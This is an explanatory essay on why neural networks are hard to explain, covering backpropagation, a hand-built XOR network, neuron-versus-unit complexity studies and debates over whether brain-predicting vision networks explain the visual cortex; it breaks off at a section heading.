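# Explanation and Understanding in Complex Neural Networks

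## Artificial neurons, networks and what there is to explain

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar functions, which are loosely modelled on nerve cells and connected so that the outputs of some are inputs to others. Engineers choose the arrangement and supply examples of the task, and a procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to the right ones, so nobody programs its behaviour line by line. Such networks recognise speech, label photographs, translate and play Go. Anyone with access to a network can inspect every number in it, but the philosophical questions about neural networks arise because that is far from enough to explain why the network gives the answers it does.

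### Units, layers and training

The building block is the artificial neuron, or unit. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number b, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function f:

output = f(w·x + b)

The expression w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on for every input. An input with a positive weight pushes the total up, and one with a negative weight pushes it down. The bias sets how large the weighted sum must be before the unit responds. Training adjusts both weights and biases, and counts of a network's "weights" or "parameters" usually include both.

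The function f must be nonlinear. If it were linear in every unit, the whole network would compute a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. The oldest choice is a threshold, where f(z) is 1 (the unit fires) when z is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), smooths that jump into an S-shaped curve. In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), as the most popular choice at the time. As an example, a threshold unit might have two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −1. It fires when x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0, which happens when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". If the bias is −2 instead, the unit fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and".

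Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, and the output layer gives the answer, such as a score for each category. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a network with several hidden layers is a deep neural network. In the survey *Deep Learning*, written around 2018, the philosopher Cameron Buckner contrasts the typical network of 1980 to 1995, which had at most three or four layers and one kind of unit, with image-recognising networks that have 5 to 250 or more layers and several kinds of unit.

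Training starts from small random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more examples. LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs and the average error to a hilly landscape, in which each correction is a step downhill. After training, engineers measure the network's performance on a test set of examples that they kept out of training.

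The difficulty lies in the hidden units, because the examples do not specify what their outputs ought to be. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, set out a rule for sharing out the error among them. The change in any weight is

Δw = η · δ · x

where x is the signal arriving along that connection, η is a small fixed number called the learning rate, and δ is the error signal of the unit at the receiving end. For an output unit, δ is the target minus the actual output, multiplied by the slope of f at that point. For a hidden unit, the computer takes the δ of every unit that it feeds, multiplies each by the weight of the connecting link, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own slope. Errors thus pass backwards from the output one layer at a time, which is why the method has the name backpropagation.

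Suppose a logistic output unit gives 0.5 where the target is 0.9. The error is 0.4 and the slope at that output is 0.25, so δ is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an incoming signal of 1, the weight goes up by 0.05. Training repeats this calculation across all the weights and examples. The method does not work with pure threshold units, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite.

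The unit is much older than this way of training it. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated nerve cells as all-or-none threshold devices and showed how to build networks of them, with fixed connections, that implement logical expressions. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a network with partly random connections that reinforcement could modify. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed what such machines cannot compute without hidden units, which nobody then had a reliable way to train. Several groups found backpropagation independently during the 1970s and 1980s, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made it widely known. It became a main tool of connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with networks of simple units. Philosophers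 still dispute connectionism's merits as a theory of mind. Most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s, but interest returned around 2006. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a deep network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories with considerably fewer errors than earlier methods, and deep learning has dominated artificial intelligence since.

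### A network worked by hand

The best-known obstacle that Minsky and Papert identified was the "exclusive or", the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two switches at the top and bottom of a staircase can control a lamp this way, so that it is on when one switch is up and the other is down.

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive or (XOR). The unit must not fire on (0, 0), so b < 0. It must fire on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding these two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0. This means the unit also fires on (1, 1), where it should not.

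Three units are enough. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both receive the two inputs, and the output unit receives h₁ and h₂:

- h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
- h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2
- the output fires if h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1

In the notation of the formula, the weights are (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the biases are −1, −2 and −1, nine numbers in total. The network's full behaviour fits in a table.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | output |
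|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The phrase "or, but not both" explains this network completely. It gives the right output for every row, and its words match the network's parts: h₁ is the "or", h₂ is the "both", and the weight of −1 between h₂ and the output is the "but not". Someone who grasps this can predict how changes to the network would affect it. Removing h₂ would leave it computing plain "or", and removing h₁ would stop the output from ever firing. Philosophers disagree about what explanation and understanding require, but they have little reason to disagree about this case.

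The phrase covers only inputs of 0 and 1, so the explanation is complete for the inputs the network was built for but not for values in between. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of university course notes, builds the same network with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 for the hidden units and 0.5 for the output. The two versions agree on the four rows of the table but differ on an input of (0.3, 0.3), because the sum of 0.6 exceeds the lower threshold in the course notes but not in the other version.

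### From nine numbers to billions

The network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained in 2012 had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. Networks with billions of weights are now common, and reading just one billion aloud at one per second would take more than thirty years. All these numbers can be inspected, just like the nine above, and each unit does the same multiplying and adding. But trying every possible input is impossible in practice. Two yes-or-no inputs allow four cases, while a picture of 28 by 28 dots, each black or white, allows about 10²³⁶.

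No one can describe such a network with a phrase like "or, but not both" either. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote that they could not say how a trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations, and that nobody they knew felt able to either. Research on the insides of trained networks has grown a great deal since then, so their remark is evidence about the state of the field in 2019, but it is still a fair description of the starting point.

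Unlike theirs, the staircase network is tiny, and a person chose its weights. Early experiments by Rumelhart and colleagues suggest that its size matters more than its hand-chosen weights in making it easy to explain. They trained a network on the exclusive or, with one hidden unit and direct links from the inputs to the output, and it reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four cases. The learned weights were −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output, and −4.2 from each input to the output. The three researchers could still work out from these weights how the network solved the problem. The hidden unit comes on when neither input is on, and it then switches the output off. When both inputs are on, their direct links together switch the output off. When only one input is on, the output stays on.

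They had similar success with parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Exclusive or is the two-input case. With four inputs and four hidden units, training produced a network in which the number of hidden units that turn on equals the number of 0s in the input, regardless of which inputs are 0. Links of alternating sign then turn this count into "odd" or "even". The network learned this larger version of the h₁ and h₂ scheme without anyone building it in.

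Another of their experiments gives an early hint of why networks can be hard to explain. A network had to pass eight patterns through three hidden units and reproduce them at its output. Three units that are each on or off have exactly eight combinations, so the researchers expected a binary code. Training often produced one, but in the run they report, some patterns left a hidden unit at 0.5, halfway between on and off. Even with only three hidden units, the network had reached a working solution that people could still read but would not have written themselves.

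### What one may want explained

Explaining a neural network can mean explaining how training produced it, how the trained network works, or what it shows about the world. Even for small networks, answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

We can already explain how training produced a network by specifying the arrangement of units, the measure of error, the rule for correcting weights and the examples, and this explanation is short. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. They conclude that, at least for now, we can understand only how a network is set up and trained, and they recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains learn and develop before asking what each connection does.

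An engineer needs the recipe to build another network, and it also explains some failures. In two runs out of hundreds on the exclusive or, Rumelhart and colleagues found that training got stuck at weights that no small correction could improve. In the case they describe, the output was still 0.5 for two of the four inputs after 6,587 presentations of each. But the rule and the four examples were the same in the failed and successful runs, so describing them alone cannot explain how a particular finished network produces its outputs, which is what a loan applicant turned down by a network wants to know.

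One question is how the trained network works. For the three threshold units, the answer was "or, but not both". That answer describes what the current weights do, so it holds whether a person or a training run set them. Most of the debate over whether neural networks are opaque concerns this question.

Understanding how a network works is different from learning about the world from it. We can learn nothing about the world from the staircase network, because whoever built it already had the table. But LeCun and colleagues mention networks that predict how mutations in DNA affect disease, and a biologist would like to learn from such a network why those mutations do harm. Knowing how the network works might not answer that question. If its predictions depended on some trace of which laboratory had processed each sample, even a perfect account of its workings would be useless for genetics.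 A researcher can also take a hint from a network's predictions and confirm it by experiment without finding out how the network arrived at them.

### Marr's levels

There are several ways to explain how a trained network works. The neuroscientist David Marr held that any information-processing system has three levels of description: what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure.

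The staircase network computes the exclusive or. It computes this function because changing either input always changes the output, which lets a person at either end of a dark staircase switch the light. It does so by counting the 1s in the input, and it outputs 1 if the count has reached one but not two. Its physical parts might be transistors on a chip, or three people passing slips of paper.

The levels are partly independent. The network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained computes the same function as the hand-made network by a different procedure, checking for "neither" instead of "at least one". McCulloch and Pitts had noticed more generally in 1943 that any expression of the kind they studied can be realised by an unlimited number of differently connected nets. So a correct statement of what a network computes is not enough to establish how the network computes it.

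A list of weights is hard to place in this scheme. It describes a procedure exactly, since it fixes every multiplication and addition. It is more abstract than a description of the chip, because the same weights can run on different machines. But it does not describe the procedure as counting. With only nine numbers, a reader can work that out from the list in a minute or two.

With a large network, the difficulty starts at the top level, where people usually specify what the network computes only by examples. LeCun and colleagues observe that two photographs of Samoyed dogs in different poses may differ more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a Samoyed and one of a white wolf, so nobody can write the function down as a short rule about pixels. We understand the physical parts and the arithmetic well, but we lack a description of the procedure in steps larger than single multiplications.

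Lillicrap and Kording call such a description an intermediate language. To pass their demanding test, the language must let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training it. The phrase "or, but not both" passes for the staircase network, since anyone who has it can work out nine suitable numbers by hand. In 2019 they knew of no language that would do the same for a network that recognises photographs or plays Go.

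## How an artificial neuron compares with a biological one

An artificial neuron, or unit, is named after the nerve cell because both turn many inputs into one output. The resemblance is limited. One line of algebra describes a unit's behaviour, while a detailed simulation of one cell from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, takes thousands of equations. Several research groups have tried to measure this difference in complexity, and their answers depend heavily on how they measured it.

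### What a cortical neuron has that a unit lacks

Most of this research concerns pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Each cell receives signals at thousands of contact points called synapses, which are spread over branches called dendrites. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage near the cell body gets high enough, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre and releases chemicals onto other cells.

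Nothing in the unit's formula corresponds to the dendrites, and the sum w·x does not depend on where the inputs arrive. On a dendrite, position matters because voltage fades as it spreads and distant branches have little effect on each other. Many synapses also have NMDA receptors, channels that pass much current only when a signal arrives while the surrounding membrane is already excited. Signals that reach neighbouring synapses together can therefore set off a local spike in that branch, while the same signals scattered over the tree would roughly add up. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, work by Panayiota Poirazi and others in 2003 showed that predicting a pyramidal cell's output takes a network of at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the threshold at the cell body.

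An artificial neuron's output depends only on its present inputs, whereas in a biological one each signal leaves a trace that can last tens of milliseconds, so the order of the signals matters. Neuromodulators, chemicals that spread across brain regions, act more slowly, changing how cells respond over seconds to minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), sees no obvious place for them in an artificial network.

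Some of this detail may not matter to what a cell computes. Maggots have a neuron that fires faster the more the maggot's body stretches, so a single number, the firing rate, conveys the amount of stretch. Where firing rates carry the information, an artificial unit's output is a reasonable stand-in for them. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found neuroscientists still divided over when rates suffice and when the timing of individual spikes matters. He guessed that rates suffice in many contexts but not all.

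### Training networks to imitate a cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest artificial network that could imitate one neuron. They used simulated neurons because nobody could record all the inputs to a living neuron together with its output. They fed each one random input spikes and trained networks to predict, from the preceding inputs, whether the neuron would fire in a given millisecond.

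They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond when the neuron fired than in a random millisecond when it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Because neurons are silent in most milliseconds, a network with an AUC of 0.99 can still miss spikes.

The three researchers began with an integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook simplification without dendrites. Each input moves its voltage up or down by 5 millivolts, and the change leaks away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. A network with a single hidden unit copied this neuron with an AUC of 0.997. Its weights were easy to interpret. They were positive for the 80 excitatory inputs, negative for the 20 inhibitory ones, and exponentially smaller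 for earlier signals. The time constant could be calculated from that curve.

The researchers next tried to copy a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a temporally convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, with an AUC of 0.991. Such a network applies the same weights at every moment to a fixed stretch of the recent past. The version in the journal *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) puts most of these networks at about 1,000 artificial units, a widely repeated figure.

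Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could now copy it, again with an AUC of 0.991. Most of the need for depth therefore came from these receptors, but not all of it, since the single hidden unit that had copied the integrate-and-fire neuron could not copy this cell. The researchers also simulated one dendritic branch with nine synapses, which a network with four hidden units could copy. One of these units responded most to signals arriving in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

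Even a single simulated neuron can be hard to understand when all its workings are known, so the problem isn't limited to networks with billions of weights. People wrote every equation in the simulated cell, so all of them are known. Yet Beniaguev and colleagues describe extracting general principles from such a simulation as a daunting task, and they trained a second, simpler model partly to understand the first.

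### How the measuring network affects the answer

Michael London, one of the three researchers, warned in Quanta Magazine against reading the figure of 1,000 units as meaning that a neuron is exactly 1,000 times as complex as a unit. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, since their training might have missed a smaller network.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found several. They used the same simulated layer 5 cell and the same standard of accuracy, an AUC of 0.991, but their model, the ELM neuron, is a recurrent network, which carries some of its state from one moment to the next. Its memory values decay at rates learned in training, and a small network with one hidden layer updates them from the latest inputs. A second version first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite.

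| Network that copies the layer 5 cell | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|
| Temporally convolutional network | about 10,000,000 |
| LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network | about 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | about 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | about 8,000 |

One variant with branches reproduced the behaviour with 5,329 parameters. Copying it can therefore take ten million parameters or five thousand, depending on what the copy is built from.

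The integrate-and-fire neuron shows how this can happen. The convolutional network that copied it took 100 inputs over the last 80 milliseconds, so its one hidden unit had 100 × 80 = 8,000 weights. A recurrent model needs far fewer because it stores the voltage instead of reconstructing it from past inputs. Every millisecond, it can multiply the old voltage by about 0.95 (e^(−1/20)) and add the new inputs, so one decay factor replaces 80 separate weights for each input.

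Spieler and colleagues attribute their saving to such a match between the model's built-in assumptions and how the neuron works. Some of it also came from anatomical knowledge. The branched version relies on information about which synapses are neighbours, and it does worse when the researchers group them wrongly.

A measure of this kind depends on the family of networks, the training method and the standard of accuracy. Changing the standard alone can change the result. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study by Balázs Ujfalussy and others in which a weighted sum of inputs with a single nonlinearity predicted the voltage of a simulated pyramidal cell with over 90 per cent accuracy. That model is quite close to an artificial unit that also takes timing into account, but voltage is easier to predict than spikes to the millisecond. The kind of cell matters too. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel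 functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found that one fixed nonlinearity was enough to model a pyramidal cell of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, as long as the sodium channels in its dendrites were blocked. With the channels working, the model needed several nonlinearities that changed over time.

Still, accurate ELM copies needed between 10 and 20 memory values, and their predictions got significantly worse without the hidden layer. By the millisecond standard, both groups' work supports the claim that a layer 5 cell does more than one artificial unit, but neither group's work supports a particular number of units per cell.

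### An index for comparing cells

If the absolute number means little, one can hold the measuring network fixed and compare cells with each other. That is the approach of Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a study that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026 under a new title. They simulated 12 pyramidal cells from rats and 12 from humans, and trained a three-layer convolutional network to copy each one. The worse the copy, the more complex they took the cell to be. To turn the AUC into a score that rises with complexity, they defined the Functional Complexity Index:

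FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9))

The denominator is the logarithm of 100, which is 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the public record of the trained networks, lists the scores of all the cells. For a rat cell from layer 2 the AUC was 0.99763:

1000 × 0.00237 = 2.37, log₁₀ 2.37 ≈ 0.375, FCI ≈ 0.19

For a human cell from layer 2/3 it was 0.99277:

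1000 × 0.00723 = 7.23, log₁₀ 7.23 ≈ 0.859, FCI ≈ 0.43

The rat cells ranged from about 0.19 to 0.25 and the human cells from about 0.31 to 0.43, so the two groups did not overlap. The averages were 0.22 and 0.38.

The index can rank the two cells in this example, but it can't show that the human cell is 2.3 times as complex as the rat cell, because that ratio depends on where the researchers chose to put the zero point of the scale. If they had put it at an AUC of 0.9999, the rat cell would score about 0.46 and the human cell about 0.62. The ratio would fall to 1.35 with no change in the cells or the networks, and the human cell would still rank higher.

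The index is somewhat noisy. Aizenbud and colleagues trained three networks for each cell and reported the lowest index, which came from the best network. One rat cell from layer 5 scored 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31 across the three, and the highest of these is level with the lowest human score. The species averages differ by much more than that, so the noise does not undermine the main finding. The researchers also report that a subset of cells kept their ranking when tested with two-layer and seven-layer networks. Those networks were also convolutional, so after the ELM result, a recurrent network would be a more informative check.

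Human cells are harder to copy partly because they are larger. Total dendritic area alone accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the index. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres for human layer 2/3 pyramidal cells, against 5.5 millimetres in rodents. The simulations have one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so larger cells also have more inputs, which probably makes them harder for a fixed network to copy too. Differences in the synapses also contributed. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank but did not disappear.

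All 24 cells are simulated. Their shapes come from real tissue, but they have spike-generating channels only in the cell body and axon, so they lack the sodium and calcium spikes that real dendrites can produce. The steep response of human NMDA receptors, which accounts for much of the difference, is also in some dispute. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) concede that it is uncertain whether NMDA spikes occur in all human neurons. They also describe another measure, the number of NMDA spikes that a modelled cell can produce at once without interference. This number is about 25 for human layer 2/3 cells and 14 for rat cells, a difference in the same direction as on the index.

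The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, goes well beyond the study. It contrasts human neurons with those of "other mammals" and suggests that the complexity of human neurons may explain human cognition, but the study compared humans only with rats and did not measure cognition.

### Exclusive or in a single cell

The staircase network needed hidden units because one threshold unit cannot compute the exclusive or. The proof assumed that a unit fires whenever its total reaches the threshold, however large the total is. Some human dendrites behave differently. Shapira and colleagues describe recordings by Albert Gidon and others, published in 2020, of calcium spikes that are largest when the input just reaches threshold and weaker when it is stronger. A unit that behaved like this could compute the exclusive or with two weights of 1, by responding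 to a total of 1 but not to 0 or 2. In Gidon's simulation of a whole cell, the upper dendrites computed it this way.

Solving the exclusive or is therefore weak evidence of great complexity, since one unusual response curve is enough. The preprint *What can a neuron compute* (2026) presents a harder test, using a method it introduces called TwinProp. The method uses a deep network that imitates a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell. Backpropagation through this digital twin finds strengths and positions for the cell's synapses that suit a given task. One modelled cell tuned this way solved both the exclusive or and ten-input parity. It also classified images and sounds much more accurately than a single unit or an integrate-and-fire neuron. Performance dropped markedly when the dendrites lost their nonlinear responses or their branching structure.

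This result shows what a cell's machinery could compute with well-set synapses. An algorithm with full access to the model set them. A living neuron has no digital twin to send errors through, so the result does not show whether one could learn parity.

### Whether brains could learn by backpropagation

Backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction. To use backpropagation, a brain would need a second connection for each existing one, running in the opposite direction with exactly the same strength, and the two would have to stay equal as learning changed them. This is called the weight transport problem, and there is no biological evidence for such precise symmetry.

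In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) reviews three further objections to backpropagation as a model of how brains learn. Backpropagation requires the exact slope of the error with respect to every weight. It computes the error at each layer from the output of the whole network, whereas biological learning seems to rely on more local signals. It also separates training from use, which brains are unlikely to do.

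Researchers have proposed several approximations to backpropagation with looser requirements. Suppose an output unit has an error signal δ of 0.1, a hidden unit feeds it through a weight of 2, and the hidden unit's slope is 0.25. Backpropagation gives the hidden unit a δ of 0.1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Under sign symmetry, the return path keeps only the sign of the weight, so +1 replaces 2 and δ is 0.025, a smaller correction in the same direction. Under feedback alignment, the return path has a fixed random strength. If that strength is −0.5, δ is −0.0125, and the first correction is in the wrong direction. The method still works surprisingly well, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. A third approach, target propagation, sends back desired activity levels instead of errors, and each layer changes its own weights to get closer to its target. Etter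 reports that sign symmetry has in some cases approached the accuracy of backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Early versions of target propagation had difficulties, but later ones have come close to backpropagation on some image tasks.

These methods show that deep networks can learn without exact weight transport, but not that brains use any of the methods. The rule by which synapses change in the brain is still unknown. Etter's own proposal draws on the brain's inhibitory cells. One class normally damps the dendrites of pyramidal cells, and a second class can silence the first when something important happens, which allows synapses to change for a time. Dopamine may add a general signal that things went better or worse than expected. Ordinary artificial networks have no such division of labour. A single unit can have positive weights to some units and negative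 weights to others, whereas most neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory. This last difference seems to be harmless, since networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units can learn as efficiently when their inhibition is set up suitably.

The objections to backpropagation concern how a network gets its weights. Two systems can reach similar solutions by different kinds of learning, so trained networks could resemble brains even though backpropagation is biologically implausible. Finding out whether they do requires comparing the networks with brain recordings.

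### Comparing networks and brains by counting neurons

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 130,000 for every unit in the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues. If one biological neuron counts as 1,000 artificial units, the ratio becomes 130 million to 1. In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, St Jules (2021) concluded that people who ignore this factor of 1,000 probably underestimate the computational power of animal brains relative to artificial networks.

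The direction of that correction is reasonable for pyramidal cells, but the factor of 1,000 is not reliable. It comes from one type of cell in one species, and only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. It also depends on the use of convolutional networks, and the ELM neuron did the same job with roughly a thousandth of the parameters. A brain made of such cells would also not be equivalent to an ordinary network with 1,000 times as many units, because in the scheme of Beniaguev and colleagues, learning changes only the first layer of each cell's copy, where the synapses are, and the remaining layers are fixed.

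A deeper problem is that copying a neuron's output exactly and doing the neuron's job take different amounts of computation. Spieler and colleagues note that no neuron has the task of reproducing another neuron's output. If the brain uses only a cell's firing rate, much of the computation needed to predict its spikes to the millisecond goes into detail that makes no difference. In the other direction, it would presumably take many noisy, spiking cells to reproduce one artificial unit's sum to several decimal places.

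In Carlsmith's estimates, the computation needed to model a neuron depends heavily on the choice of model. An integrate-and-fire model needs about 5,000 arithmetic operations per second per neuron, while some deep-network models need between ten million and ten billion, or 2,000 to two million times as many. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the whole brain's performance, given the right software, but stressed that there was no consensus.

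A network with as many units as a mouse has neurons is not necessarily as complex as a mouse's brain, because its units lack cellular detail that neurons have. It may still be as capable at a given task, since artificial networks beat the best human players at chess and Go with far fewer units than a human brain has neurons. Counting units or cells cannot settle whether the missing detail matters to a theory of thought.

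## Whether networks that predict brain activity explain the brain

A network trained only to label photographs can predict fairly well how cells in a monkey's visual cortex respond to photographs. For that reason neuroscientists have used such networks as models of vision for more than a decade. Some also regard the networks as explanations of what the cells do. The argument for that view has three premises:

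1. Networks trained on a task such as object recognition predict neural responses better than other models do.
2. The networks that predict best share something with the brain, such as the features they extract from an image.
3. What they share explains why the neurons respond as they do.

If all three premises are true, the networks explain the responses at least in part. Even critics mostly grant the first. The dispute is about the second, and about how much a network must share with a brain for the third to hold.

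### Measuring the match

Daniel Yamins and others reported the founding result of this research in 2013 and 2014. As Linsley, Feng and Serre recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the monkey's visual system. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped that part of the brain.

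No unit in such a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers need a step that links the two. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, describe the usual one. They show the network the images that the animal or person saw, and note the outputs z of the units in one layer. For each recording site they then fit a weighted sum of those outputs:

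ŷ = w·z + b

They choose w and b to make the following quantity as small as possible over the training images, where y is the recorded response:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a sum over thousands of units could fit the training images perfectly and fail on new ones. The fitting does not change the network's own weights. Finally, the researchers correlate predicted with recorded responses on images they left out of the fitting. Because a neuron's response to the same image varies slightly from one showing to the next, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, so they divide the result by the highest correlation this noise allows. If the raw correlation is 0.6 and that limit is 0.8, the score is 0.75.

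This score, the network's neural predictivity, depends on the linear map as well as on the network. In one comparison by Gokce and colleagues, the maps had 230 million parameters on average, almost four times as many as the whole network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained in 2012. Fitting the map to more images raised scores more than training the network further did. However, a more elaborate map, partly shared between subjects, scored slightly better on average with about a tenth as many parameters, so the match is not due to the map's sheer size.

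Since 2018 a public leaderboard called Brain-Score has ranked networks by how well they predict data from a collection of neural and behavioural experiments.

### Whether better networks predict the brain better

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT better. If that trend had continued, it would have supported the second premise, since engineers and evolution would seem to be converging on the same solution. Linsley and colleagues report that the trend has reversed. On Brain-Score, networks' predictions improved until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, scores fell as accuracy rose further.

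The same pattern appeared in a second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. This analysis included hundreds of networks from a public library covering a decade of computer vision, and used a version of ImageNet on which other researchers had carefully measured human accuracy. 111 networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The reported trends follow the best predictors at each level of accuracy, so they show a falling upper limit on prediction, and the decline need not hold for every accurate network.

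Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks rely on features that people do not use. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that helped to identify the object, and the researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The best match captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. The researchers then trained networks to classify objects while keeping their maps close to the human ones, and these networks predicted IT significantly better. This result is stronger evidence for the suspicion than the trend alone, because the researchers changed the features and observed the effect. It also suggests that the decline comes from how engineers now train networks, not from a limit of deep networks in general.

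Other recent results look more favourable to the old trend. Gokce and colleagues tested over 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and humans. As they increased training data and computing power, predictivity levelled off but did not fall. More accurate networks predicted activity better in every brain region examined. In one set of monkey IT recordings that Linsley and colleagues also used, the correlation between accuracy and predictivity was 0.83.

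The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. The correlation of 0.83 includes networks of every accuracy, even those trained on only a few hundred images, which could hardly recognise anything. Among the ImageNet-trained networks that Gokce and colleagues class as high-accuracy, the correlation was still 0.67, but that class starts at 40 per cent accuracy. The correlation could be that high even if the match to the brain improved between 40 and 70 per cent accuracy and then declined modestly. The 0.67 is also an average over all eight datasets, most of which do not come from monkey IT.

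Their own experiments also show that predictivity can rise while accuracy falls. When they trained one network further on brain recordings, its average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Both changes are small, but all five networks they tried showed the same pattern. Gokce and Schrimpf's earlier *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that, with larger networks and more data, the match with behaviour kept improving after neural predictivity had levelled off.

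In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) took a more controlled approach. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabelled images, varying its size, the amount of training and the kind of image. Larger versions matched human brain scans better. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, a consistent but small gain for a fiftyfold increase in size. The gain appeared mainly in high-level areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and less in early visual areas.

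This study differs from that of Linsley and colleagues in almost every respect. Raugel and colleagues used human scans, which pool the activity of large populations of cells, rather than electrodes in monkeys, which pick up one neuron or a few. They compared sizes within one family of networks and did not relate how well the networks matched the brain to how accurately they recognised objects. Larger networks within a family can match the brain better even if the families that are now most accurate are worse models of IT than older ones.

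The studies disagree about whether predictivity flattens or declines for the most advanced networks, but all show diminishing returns. None gives reason to expect that engineering progress alone will yield much better models of the visual cortex.

### What a high score leaves untested

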